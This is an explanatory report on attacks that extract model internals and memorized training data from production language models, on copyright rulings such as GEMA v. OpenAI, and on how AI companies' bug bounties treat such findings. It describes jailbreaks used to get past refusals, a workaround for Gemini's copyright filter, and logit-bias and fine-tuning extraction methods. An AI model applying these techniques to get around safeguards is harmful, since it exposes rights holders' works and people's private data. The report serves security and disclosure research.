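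Ellis and colleagues found another way to estimate the hidden size. They sent strange prompts, such as mixtures of unrelated scripts, that leave a model very unsure what comes next. They sampled each prompt until a large set of tokens had all appeared at least once for every prompt, and recorded each token's log probability. These values fill in a table like the one in the five-token example, without using any bias.

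The results were much worse than in 2024. On 32 open models, the estimate was off by 23% on average. It was exactly right for four models and within 10% for 12. Models with billions of weights needed more than 200 billion tokens, which would cost more than $200,000 at one dollar per million. The method also doesn't recover the matrix. The stricter APIs therefore turned an exact measurement costing a few hundred dollars into a rough and far more expensive one.

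The researchers also estimated a model's number of layers and total weights from the time it took to begin answering. For models with at least three billion weights, the average error in these estimates was up to about 53%. Restricting log probabilities does not prevent estimates based on timing.

In October, Chen and Gong (2026) showed in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that a provider that keeps logit bias but hides all probabilities still leaks information through rounding. Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the earlier attacks could recover only the differences between scores. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between the numbers they can store double at each power of two. A score that a bias pushes just past 32 is therefore rounded more coarsely than one that stays just below 32, and this can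 change which token the model outputs.

Chen and Gong chose biases that exploit this and recovered the actual values of two scores from at most 52 answers, provided they already knew the rough range of the scores. In a separate experiment, they recovered the complete 512-by-64 final matrix of a small model, up to a transformation. Both results come from open models. The method would probably be harder to use on a commercial service, because it assumes that a model gives the same scores each time it reads the same prompt, and Finlayson and colleagues had found that OpenAI's API did not.

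Chen and Gong's proposed fix again changes the surrounding software. The serving program subtracts the largest score from all the others before it adds any bias, which removes the information that the rounding exposed. In their controlled tests, this stopped the leak without changing the model's choice of tokens.

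## Extracting books from four companies' models (2025 to 2026)

In August and September 2025, Ahmed Ahmed and three colleagues at Stanford and Yale tried to extract whole books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. In their paper, *Extracting books from production language models*, published in January 2026, they report a run in which Claude reproduced nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The team notified all four companies and waited 90 days, as the researchers who found the 2023 attack on ChatGPT had done. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the models.

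OpenAI and Google had restricted API options to protect their models' final layers, but such restrictions would not have prevented the book extraction, because the text came out in ordinary answers. Book extraction also belongs less clearly in a security process than the 2023 attack, which exposed people's contact details, because books like the Harry Potter novels are already on sale.

### Asking for the opening, then for more

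The researchers began each test by splitting the first sentence or two of a book into two parts. They gave the model the first part and told it to continue exactly as in the original. If the answer contained an unbroken run of words covering at least 60% of the second part, they went on to the rest of the book. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied straight away, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the team used a jailbreak, an automated method of getting past a model's trained refusals.

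The team then repeatedly asked the model to continue, stopping when it refused, wrote a phrase such as "THE END" or had received a fixed number of requests. They joined the answers into one text and compared it with the book. The only text they supplied from the book was its opening words, so any later passage that matched had to come from the model.

The researchers set the answer length separately for each model, partly because longer answers triggered some companies' safeguards. Even the shorter answers could be several times longer than 50 tokens, so a filter that compared each one with an index of the training data should have caught the recited passages.

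### How the team scored a recited book

The 50-token standard from 2023 shows whether a model has memorized a passage, but not how much of a book it can recite. Exact comparison doesn't work well over a whole novel either, because a model that writes "grey" for "gray" breaks one long match into two. The team therefore devised near-verbatim recall, the share of a book's words that the model reproduces in long, nearly exact passages. They calculated it in four steps:

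1. Find the runs of words that appear in both the book and the model's text, in the same order.
2. Join neighboring runs if at most 2 words separate them, then discard any run shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining runs if at most 10 words separate them, then discard any run shorter than 100 words.
4. Add up the matching words that are left, without the gaps, and divide by the number of words in the book.

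In both joining steps, the gap must be about the same length in the book and in the model's text. This keeps the method from joining unrelated passages.

Suppose an invented book has 1,000 words and the model's text matches it in five places:

| Run | Matching words | Words since the previous run | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | | Joins B in step 2 |
| B | 30 | 1 | Joins A in step 2, making 90 words |
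| C | 40 | 8 | Joins A and B in step 3, making 130 words |
| D | 12 | 250 | Drops out in step 2 |
| E | 70 | 300 | Drops out in step 3 |

Only the joined passage of 130 words remains, so near-verbatim recall is 130/1,000, or 13%. Counting every matching run would have given 212 words, or 21.2%.

The score does not count Run E, even though it is nearly twice as long as the 38 or so words that researchers usually accept as evidence of memorization. The score can also miss passages that the model reproduces out of order. The team preferred missing some real extraction to counting a coincidence, so the score is a lower bound on how much text was extracted.

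None of the four companies has published its training data, so the team also had to rule out other explanations for the extracted text. They tried the method on *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on 31 July 2025, long after the models' training data ended, and all four models failed the opening test. One book is a weak control, but it's hard to see how a model could produce thousands of consecutive words of a novel by chance.

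### Harry Potter and the other books

The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Model | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage (words) | Requests to continue | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 480 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 31 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 171 | $2.44 |
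| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 52 | $8.16 |

The longest passage extracted from Gemini was about thirteen times as long as the longest one the 2023 attack recovered from ChatGPT, and the team got it without a jailbreak.

The models reproduced far less of most of the other books. The team tried thirteen in all, every one under copyright in the United States except *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*, and recall was 10% or less in most tests. Claude was the exception, reproducing at least 94% of the Harry Potter novel, George Orwell's *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. All four models failed the opening test on Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*.

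Even these results probably overstate how much of an ordinary book the models would reproduce, because the team mostly chose famous books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized heavily. But a low percentage of a book can still be a lot of text. Grok 3 reproduced 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words, more than the roughly 3,200 that GPT-4.1 reproduced from Harry Potter.

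GPT-4.1 scored zero on *A Game of Thrones*. It wrote a scene with the right characters and similar events, but different wording. Copyright can cover close imitation that isn't word for word, so a score of zero doesn't settle the legal question, which the researchers left to others.

GPT-4.1's low score on Harry Potter is also a poor measure of how much it had memorized. The model recited text from the first chapter and then refused to continue. The researchers extracted more when they restarted at the beginning of each chapter and repeated refused requests. The refusals were inconsistent, so a request that failed once could succeed later.

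In an early experiment, the team extracted the first four chapters of *The Great Gatsby* through the ChatGPT website but couldn't reliably do so through the API. A developer that tests only one of the two may therefore miss a leak in the other.

### Why the scores don't rank the companies

The researchers warn repeatedly against using these numbers to decide which company's model memorizes most or leaks most easily. They wanted to find out whether extraction was possible, so they tuned the settings for each model to extract as much text as they could, and mostly reported the best run. They used a jailbreak on only two of the four models. The amount of text they got from Gemini varied considerably with two settings that discourage repetition, and the values that worked best for Harry Potter were not always the best for other books.

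The Harry Potter run on Claude cost about 49 times as much as the one on Gemini, and Claude's high price limited how many books the team could test. A fair comparison would need many more books and the same effort on every model. How the models rank matters little for a disclosure, since a single recited book is enough to show that a model's safeguards failed.

### A follow-up with a looser score

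Nobody can now repeat the January study exactly, because production models change and companies withdraw them. The closest thing to a replication is another team's paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of other books. They report that the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, and that fine-tuning a model on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make it recite books by more than 30 unrelated authors.

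These percentages are not comparable with near-verbatim recall, because Liu and colleagues counted a word as reproduced if it fell in a matching run of at least five words. By that rule, all five runs in the invented example would count, and so would a stock phrase such as "at the end of the".

A. Feder Cooper, who co-wrote the January study, published a detailed objection in September. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, argues that the headline figures rest on an invalid measurement, for several reasons:

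- Five words is far below the usual minimum of about 37.
- The team generated 100 answers for each excerpt, so it searched about 100 times as much text as the book contains for short matches.
- If a short phrase matched once, the score marked every place in the book where that phrase occurs.
- The summaries were about half as long as the excerpts and kept their order of events, so they could give away some of the wording. The team removed overlaps of five or more words between prompt and answer, but subtler hints could remain.

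Liu and colleagues' own figures support much of this. When they tested models on authors outside the customization data, the average score was 48.5%, but about 77% of the words counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. Those longer runs amount to a little under 3% of an average book.

However, the models reproduced large parts of a few books in long runs. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* and Gemini reproduced 41.6% of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens* in runs of at least 50 words. Cooper accepts the long runs as genuine extraction. Before customization, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average and never matched more than 26 words in a row. So customization did make the models output memorized text, as in the earlier experiments with OpenAI's customization service, but for a typical book they output far less than the headline suggests.

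Cooper also wrote that the paper lacked negative controls, or tests of how high the score goes when nothing has been memorized. The current version reports two, which compare the test books with unrelated books and with text generated for them. Liu and colleagues report that chance matches are well below their results. This partly answers the objection, but the controls can't measure how much information a summary contains about its own book.

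An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports the idea that alignment hides memorized text rather than removing it. Meta released its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion weights, in both base and aligned versions. The base version readily reproduced text from books and the aligned version hardly did, but customizing the aligned version on Murakami's writing brought back most of the missing text.

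Cooper helped devise the competing measure and so is not a neutral party, but anyone can check the objection against the published method. Cooper raised some concerns privately with the lead author in March 2026, before the paper came out, and went public after people involved in copyright suits, or considering them, asked about citing it. The note describes this as a matter of "responsible disclosure", the older name for coordinated disclosure. The risk here is that a mistaken measurement could mislead a court.

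### Ninety days and no reported fix

The January team notified Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI within weeks of discovering that its method worked, and said it would publish after 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the notice. The researchers mention no reply from xAI.

| Date | Days since the notice | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 September 2025 | 0 | The team notifies the four companies |
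| 11 November 2025 | 63 | A court in Munich rules against OpenAI over memorized song lyrics |
| 29 November 2025 | 81 | The team sees that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is gone from Claude's chat interface |
| 9 December 2025 | 91 | The disclosure window closes, and the method still works on some of the systems |
| January 2026 | | The team publishes |

The researchers do not link the removal of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to their notice, and companies routinely withdraw older models. Removing it would have fixed the problem only if its successors had memorized less or had better safeguards, and the researchers did not test those models.

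The disclosure statement doesn't name the systems on which the method still worked in December, so outsiders can't tell which companies had changed something. An advisory about ordinary software normally lists the affected versions.

The embargo protected very few people, because hardly anyone would pay $120 and send 480 requests for a novel that costs a few dollars. Extracting the text from Gemini cost much less, but almost a quarter of it was missing. The researchers also point out that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

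Authors and publishers had the most at stake, but they didn't receive the notice. In June 2025, two American judges had ruled, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, that training a model on books can be fair use, a defense that allows some copying without permission. Both noted that the authors who sued hadn't shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. Such evidence now existed for some books and models, but rights holders couldn't use it until January. Three months is a short time in a lawsuit, so the delay probably did little harm, but it favored the companies.

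The companies could have used the time to improve their filters. Google already had one that sometimes made Gemini return an empty answer with a notice about reciting copyrighted material, but the team found a way around it. Google could probably have blocked that workaround before December, though it isn't known whether it did.

Warning the companies first probably helped the researchers too. OpenAI forbids users from deliberately making its models recite training data, so a record of the warning would help if a company complained. The delay also gave the companies a chance to point out mistakes.

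Publishing without a fix was consistent with Project Zero's policy, which the team cited. But a deadline puts pressure on a company only if it would be embarrassed to be seen ignoring a defect, and it's not clear that the four companies regarded their models' ability to recite books as that kind of defect.

### Security flaw or legal exposure

Extracting a published novel from a model can show a security team that the model retains long passages of its training data and that the safeguards meant to hold them back don't work. The recitation isn't itself a security flaw if a flaw must reveal a secret or harm the person who asked for the text. However, a memorized private document could be extracted the same way. Books are easier to test because a researcher can check every word against a published copy.

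The legal exposure comes from the copying itself, so it would exist even if no attacker ever used the method. That gives authors and publishers a reason to look for extraction and companies a reason to dispute it, which makes the finding harder to handle as an ordinary bug report.

In its dispute with the *New York Times*, OpenAI (2024) called regurgitation, its word for reciting training text, a rare bug and described memorization as "a rare failure of the learning process". OpenAI complained that the *Times* had mentioned seeing such output but refused to share examples, despite OpenAI's commitment to investigate and fix any issues. It also said that in July 2023 it had withdrawn a ChatGPT feature immediately after learning that the feature could reproduce current web content in unintended ways.

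A software company might complain in the same way about an incomplete bug report. But a newspaper preparing to sue has little reason to send one, because a fix would make its evidence harder to reproduce. OpenAI also took a risk by describing the problem so openly. A lawyer for the *Times* told Fortune that OpenAI had conceded in the statement that it used the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the *New York Times*' lawsuit, which sought damages. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024), OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its models, but also described regurgitation as a problem that it was working to fix. OpenAI portrayed the *Times*' examples as contrived attacks. At about the same time, Dropbox, a customer that wanted a repair, reported similar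 findings of memorized text, which OpenAI confirmed as a vulnerability and gave permission to publish.

Confirming an extraction report can also contradict a company's earlier statements. Liu and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2023 statement to the U.S. Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and a similar claim by Google. Such a company has a legal reason to acknowledge a report about recited books without confirming it, even if its engineers consider the finding a defect. Google excludes copyright findings from its bug bounty.

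It would be sensible for the security team to accept the report as evidence that the safeguards fail, without taking a position on whether anyone infringed a copyright. This would give the finder someone to report to, but it wouldn't remove the legal risk, because a court might still order the company to hand over its correspondence about the finding.

### The Munich ruling and its appeal

On 11 November 2025, about two months into the embargo, a court in Munich decided a case about memorization. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over song lyrics by nine well-known German authors. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that both sides agreed the lyrics had been in the training data of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so GEMA didn't have to prove what a secret training set contained.

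Extracting the lyrics didn't require a jailbreak. The court found that a plain question, such as asking for the lyrics or chorus of a named song, could make ChatGPT reproduce large parts of the text almost word for word. It rejected OpenAI's arguments that its models store statistical patterns and that users control the output through their prompts. It also held that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were stored.

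*Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) reports that the court treated memorization in the model and output to a user as separate acts of copying. A German exception for text and data mining covers the copies a developer makes to assemble its training data, but the court held that it doesn't cover the training itself.

The court granted GEMA's main claims, including damages, but dismissed a claim that OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters, as Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

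In the terms the 2023 team used, the ruling covers the vulnerability as well as the exploit, so it calls for a stricter fix than most security teams would ask for. An output filter would leave the lyrics in the weights, and the court considered that a copy in itself. OpenAI would have to remove the lyrics from the weights or run the model outside Germany, which might satisfy the storage order without changing the model.

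OpenAI appealed. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that the company said the ruling misunderstood the technology, because models learn statistical relationships and don't store copies of their training data that anyone can simply retrieve. This describes how models handle most of their training data fairly well, but it poorly describes text that a model recites when a user asks for it by title, which is the only kind the court had to decide about.

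As of 31 July 2026, there was no final decision. On that day, the same Munich chamber ruled largely for GEMA in a similar case against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. GEMA had entered the original lyrics, the title and a musical style, but nothing about the melody. According to an account by DATEV, a German service company for tax advisers, the court again found copying both in the model and in its output. Suno can still appeal. Rhein-Zeitung's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* points out that a British court reached the opposite conclusion in 2025, finding that the model in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images didn't store its training data. For now, whether memorized text in a model's weights counts as a copy depends on the country, and perhaps on the model.

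### Whole books in a model anyone can download

The problem is harder when the developer has already released the model's weights. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured how much 14 such models had memorized from 200 books. They divided each book into overlapping passages of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters, which gave about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model, given the first 50 tokens, would write exactly the next 50. They counted the passage as extractable if this probability was at least one in a thousand, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

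Because the researchers had the weights, they could compute these probabilities directly instead of sending thousands of prompts and checking for a match. Outsiders can't do this with Claude or GPT-4.1, since the companies' APIs don't return the probabilities of a text the user chooses. The evidence about open models is therefore more precise, even though the production models most people use are a greater concern.

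Most of the 14 models hadn't memorized most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B was the main exception, having memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost in full. Given a few opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it generates a near-exact copy, which is the same every time because the procedure involves no random choices.

These results don't clearly favor either side in the lawsuits, as the researchers point out. They undermine the defense that models contain only statistical correlations, but they also make it harder for one author to sue on behalf of all authors, since a model may have memorized that author's book and almost nothing of another's.

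If a court decided that a model is an infringing copy, American law would allow it to order the model destroyed, as courts have done with bootleg DVDs. Cooper and colleagues also note that fair use may be harder to argue for an open-weight model, because its developer gives the memorized text to everyone who downloads the model instead of only using it internally. A company that runs its own model could comply with a destruction order by deleting the weights and training again, but Meta has no control over the copies of Llama 3.1 70B that other people have downloaded.

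## What Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others accept as a report

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and the software company Red Hat have all published rules on which findings about AI they treat as security reports. Most of them turn away reports about what a model writes and send the finder to another channel. Their rules on leaked training data differ more. Microsoft rates such leaks by how sensitive the data is. Google's first rules accepted them only if the data was sensitive and not already public, and its current program doesn't list them among its categories. OpenAI handles them outside its bug bounty.

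Several of these rules have changed since 2023, so the date of a finding can decide whether it qualifies.

| Rules | Published | Still in force? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google's criteria for AI bug reports | 26 October 2023 | No, replaced in October 2025 |
| Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program | 6 October 2025 | Yes, as of June 2026 |
| Microsoft's severity ratings for AI | August 2023 | Yes, as of March 2026 |
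| OpenAI's security bounty | April 2023 | Yes, as of March 2026 |
| OpenAI's safety bounty | 25 March 2026 | Yes, as of its launch |
| Anthropic's public bounty | Current policy dates from 7 May 2026 | Yes, as of May 2026 |
| Red Hat's ratings for AI models | Undated | Yes, as of April 2026 |

### Google's 2023 criteria and their replacement

Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI bug reports while the embargo on the repeated-word attack still had a month to run. Most of the team behind that attack worked at Google DeepMind, but Google did not connect the two. The criteria covered model-level findings as follows:

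- Google accepted training data extraction if the researcher reconstructed training examples word for word and they leaked "sensitive, non-public information". It excluded public or nonsensitive text.
- It accepted model theft if the attacker extracted the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. It excluded imprecise extraction.
- It excluded jailbreaks and false answers that users produced in their own sessions.
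- It excluded findings that looked like copyright problems, for which it had a separate channel.
- It excluded anything it already knew about.

A leaked item therefore had to be both sensitive and non-public. A home address would not qualify if it also appeared on a public web page. The criteria also mistakenly describe training data extraction as "also called membership inference". Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data, which an attacker can do without recovering any text.

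Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which still contained the 2023 criteria in March 2025, based rewards on an attack's impact and probability. A high-impact attack earned up to $13,337 if it was highly probable and $1,337 if it was improbable. The repeated-word attack would be hard to place on this scale because the attacker could not choose which strangers' details it revealed.

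In October 2025, Google announced a dedicated AI bug bounty program and moved all AI issues into it from its older abuse program (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*). In TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*, the managers who ran the program admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear".

Google still excludes jailbreaks, and it now groups them with alignment issues as content problems. It says a reward program isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Kotsovinos and Flynn add that the feedback function inside each product records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behavior and correct it through "long-term, model-wide safety training".

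SecurityWeek's list of the reports Google accepts includes attacks that change a victim's account, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, steal model parameters or deny service. No class is named for training data. The leak class looks closest to training data extraction, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as covering the user's own information, such as private emails. A stranger's phone number in memorized text doesn't clearly fit. Google also accepts other security and abuse issues at its discretion, so a researcher could still try reporting such a leak.

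Google may now include training data extraction under data leaks, or it may have dropped it. Either way, finders can no longer point to a rule on training data, as they could in 2024, and have to argue by analogy.

Google's rule on model theft also seems to have become narrower. The forum essay quotes the current wording as "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters", whereas the 2023 criteria required exact parameters. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reports a reward of up to $5,000 for model theft, a quarter of the $20,000 base reward for taking over a victim's account in a major product.

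### Microsoft's ratings by sensitivity

Microsoft, by contrast, lists extraction from a model as a type of vulnerability whatever the data, and bases the severity on how sensitive the data is. It calls this class "inferential information disclosure", where an attacker uses the model, typically through its ordinary interface, to infer something about its training data, its weights or other people's inputs.

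Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* contrasts leaks through a model's responses with the theft of its weights from a badly configured storage account, which falls under the older class of information disclosure. Microsoft would therefore put the leak of a customer's email through an open server in a different class from a leak through a chatbot that recites it.

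Microsoft rates the main types as follows, on a scale that runs from Low through Moderate and Important to Critical:

| Type | What the attacker learns | Confidential | General | Public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference | A sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
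| Attribute inference | Missing details of a partly known record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Training data reconstruction | A copy of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Input extraction | What another user typed | Important | Low | Low |
| Model stealing | The model's architecture or weights | Critical | Important | Low |

The last three columns describe whatever the attacker is after, which for model stealing is the weights. Microsoft excludes prompt extraction (getting a model to reveal its operator's instructions) regardless of what the instructions contain.

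Microsoft accepts a finding in this class only if an attacker can reach "a sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", but it doesn't say what level is sufficient. Text from a model may be invented, unlike a file downloaded from a server. In the 2023 attack, most of the text that looked like personal information was real, but the team could trace only a minority of the passages that its automatic score flagged as memorized. An attacker who wanted contact details would therefore have had much more reason to trust the output than one who wanted passages in general.

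Microsoft's table also rates the company's secrets above other people's. Stealing confidential weights is Critical, while reconstructing confidential training records is only Important, the same rating as stealing weights classed as "General". There is some logic to this, because a stolen model may expose the training records as well. In Microsoft's earlier guidance, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) pointed out that an attacker can use a recreated model to make inferences about the training data and to develop new attacks offline. That argument doesn't apply to a partial theft, such as the recovery of a final layer.

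The 2019 guidance, which now refers readers to the newer ratings, also described "equation solving", in which an attacker queries a model and works out its unknown values from the probabilities it returns. Carlini and colleagues did something similar to OpenAI's models more than four years later.

### OpenAI's two bounties and its address for research

OpenAI opened a bug bounty in April 2023 (Pringle, 2023), three months before Milad Nasr noticed the repeated-word behavior. It runs on Bugcrowd, a platform that manages such programs. Since that year, OpenAI has argued that model safety issues don't fit a bounty because "they are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and that dealing with them often takes substantial research.

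The November 2025 version of OpenAI's rules excludes anything about the content of prompts and responses unless it has a "directly verifiable security impact" on a service the program covers. OpenAI asks people to report problems with a model's behavior through a web form and offers no reward for those reports.

The rules make an exception relevant to the findings described so far. "In some very limited cases", OpenAI may reward academic research on model safety, the disclosure of model weights, training data and related concerns. It asks researchers to send their papers to disclosure@openai.com. OpenAI also extends its safe harbor, a promise of protection for researchers who follow the rules, to work on model issues.

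An OpenAI researcher can judge a complicated result better than a contractor triaging bug reports. But the address suits people who write papers, and a user who notices a stranger's phone number in an answer would more naturally use the feedback form.

OpenAI (2026) launched a second program, the Safety Bug Bounty, for issues that pose a real risk of abuse or harm without meeting the definition of a security vulnerability. It covers three areas:

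- agents, meaning models that take actions for a user, which an attacker tricks into doing harm or leaking the user's data;
- leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including information related to a model's reasoning;
- ways around account restrictions and similar controls.

Jailbreaks remain out of scope. For flaws outside the three areas, OpenAI may pay case by case if the finder identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Finders can thus try to answer the old objection that model issues lack a discrete fix.

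The forum essay criticizes this program as too narrow. OpenAI's announcement requires findings to be reproducible at least 50% of the time only for attacks in which a third party's text hijacks an agent, but the essay objects to the threshold as if it applied to all findings. The essay also reports that OpenAI had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, with a recent average payment of $250. If so, the program has had little effect so far, though the essay's author favors the explanation that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust.

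### Anthropic, Red Hat and Mozilla's bounty

Anthropic limits its public bounty to vulnerabilities in its "infrastructure and code". In the policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic excludes issues with model content and responses, such as jailbreaks and hallucinations, and asks people to email them to a separate address with enough detail to replicate them. The policy doesn't mention training data, but a passage of training data that a model recites is plainly part of its response.

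Anthropic does pay for one kind of model-level finding. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), accepted participants can earn up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts, if it gets detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that an earlier version of the program also accepted only repeatable flaws with far-reaching consequences. OpenAI has run similar private contests, including its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025), which challenged participants to find one prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all of the contest's ten questions. Both companies decided in advance what would count as success, which is much harder to do for an open-ended bounty.

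Red Hat, known for its Linux software, also distributes AI models and rates flaws in them. It treats a weakness as a security vulnerability if an attacker can exploit it to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. It gives a Moderate rating to flaws that let attackers "steal other users' data from the model". Flaws described as letting attackers read other users' data, with no mention of the model, are rated Important or Critical. Red Hat doesn't explain why it rates the model flaws lower. It classes unexpected behavior as a safety issue, not a vulnerability, if the behavior affects none of the three properties and falls outside the model's documented purpose.

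Researchers can also report flaws to 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for other companies' models. Its *Program Scope* covers models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and others. 0DIN pays up to $15,000 for "extracting or deducing" a model's weights and architectural details, but has no category for training data. It pays $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaks, although it won't pay for copyright violations in some models, including xAI's Grok 4.

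### The three findings under each set of rules

No company has published a ruling on the repeated-word, weight-recovery or book finding under any of these rules. The results in the table are interpretations of the written rules, and a company could decide otherwise. They assume that researchers had found the same flaw in a model the rules cover.

| Rules | Repeated-word finding (2023) | Weight-recovery finding (2024) | Book finding (2025–2026) |
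| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 2023 | Out of scope, since the text came from the public web | Unclear, since the hidden size was exact but the final layer was not | Out of scope as a copyright issue |
| Google, 2025 | No named class, so at Google's discretion | Probably out of scope, since the weights were not complete | Out of scope as a copyright issue |
| Microsoft | Low, if text from the web counts as public | Critical on a literal reading | Low at most |
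| OpenAI, security bounty | Out of scope, but suited to the research address | Suited to the research address, which covers weights | Out of scope, but suited to the research address |
| OpenAI, safety bounty | Case by case | In scope as a leak of proprietary information | Probably out of scope |
| Anthropic, public bounty | Out of scope, with a separate address | Unclear, since the leak came through API options | Out of scope, with a separate address |
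| Red Hat | Moderate, if the people named count as users | No rating fits | Not a vulnerability |
| 0DIN | No named class | In scope, up to $15,000 | Possibly in scope as a jailbreak, depending on the model |

OpenAI acted on both the repeated-word report and Dropbox's, although its bounty program would probably have excluded them. A company may therefore act on a report that doesn't qualify for a reward.

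Google's 2023 criteria could support either answer in the weight-recovery column, depending on how the word "exact" is applied. Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer only up to a transformation that no outsider can undo, so it is hard to call the weights exact. But they did find the exact hidden size, which is a detail of the architecture. The finding looks weaker under the 2025 wording because the final layer is only a small part of a model. Still, Google had thought the problem serious enough to change its API in 2024.

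Microsoft's rules give the opposite result. They define model stealing to include inferring a model's architecture or weights, and the paper did both in part. On a literal reading, a $200 measurement of one number is therefore Critical if Microsoft treats that number as confidential. Microsoft's own example, a functionally equivalent copy of the model, is a far more serious theft. Its staff would probably rate the measurement lower, since they use the table as a guideline and also consider how easy an attack is.

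### What a narrow scope saves

Google has explained its narrow scope in the most detail. Its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, from late 2024, gives three reasons for excluding jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the attacker's own session. It is hard to tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, which matters because only the first reporter gets a reward. Any model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be impossible.

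The first reason applies poorly to training data extraction, because an attacker typing into their own session can extract another person's phone number.

The words "poem" and "company" both led ChatGPT to leak text, and they are surely one flaw. Dropbox's two-token phrases are harder to classify because they extracted text memorized in the same way but also exposed a gap in a filter that OpenAI had since built. Anthropic pays one bounty for all vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause, and Google pays nothing for issues it already knows about. A company that applied either rule strictly could treat every extraction after the first as a duplicate, because memorization was the cause each time. Dropbox would then have earned nothing for a finding that led OpenAI to improve its defenses.

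Google also describes the difficulty of reproducing a report. A flaw may appear once in a hundred attempts, and staff can't tell whether they have made a mistake, the report is wrong, or they need to keep trying. If a prompt works with probability p, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a flaw appears in 1% of attempts, a person who tries 20 times has only an 18% chance of seeing it, and needs about 300 attempts to reach 95%. If it appears in half of attempts, five are enough for 97%. OpenAI's 50% threshold therefore makes reports easier for staff to check. It would be a poor test for an extraction attack, because an attacker doesn't need any single prompt to work reliably. The repeated-word attack produced memorized text in only a minority of its output and still recovered more than 10,000 passages for $200.

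Checking an extraction report is also easier to automate than checking a jailbreak, because a program can test whether 50 tokens match a document, while a person has to judge whether an answer is harmful. A developer has its own training data, so it could run the finder's script a few thousand times and search for matches. Building the tools would take some engineering, but the developer could reuse them for later reports.

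Google received a little over 140 reports in the first year, or fewer than three a week. About one in six led to a product change, which Google says is similar to the rate across its whole reward program. These figures are weak evidence of what would happen if Google widened the scope, since a program that paid for jailbreaks would presumably attract many more reports. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that one invited event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) gives Google's AI-related payments for 2025 as $890,000 out of $17.1 million, or about 5%.

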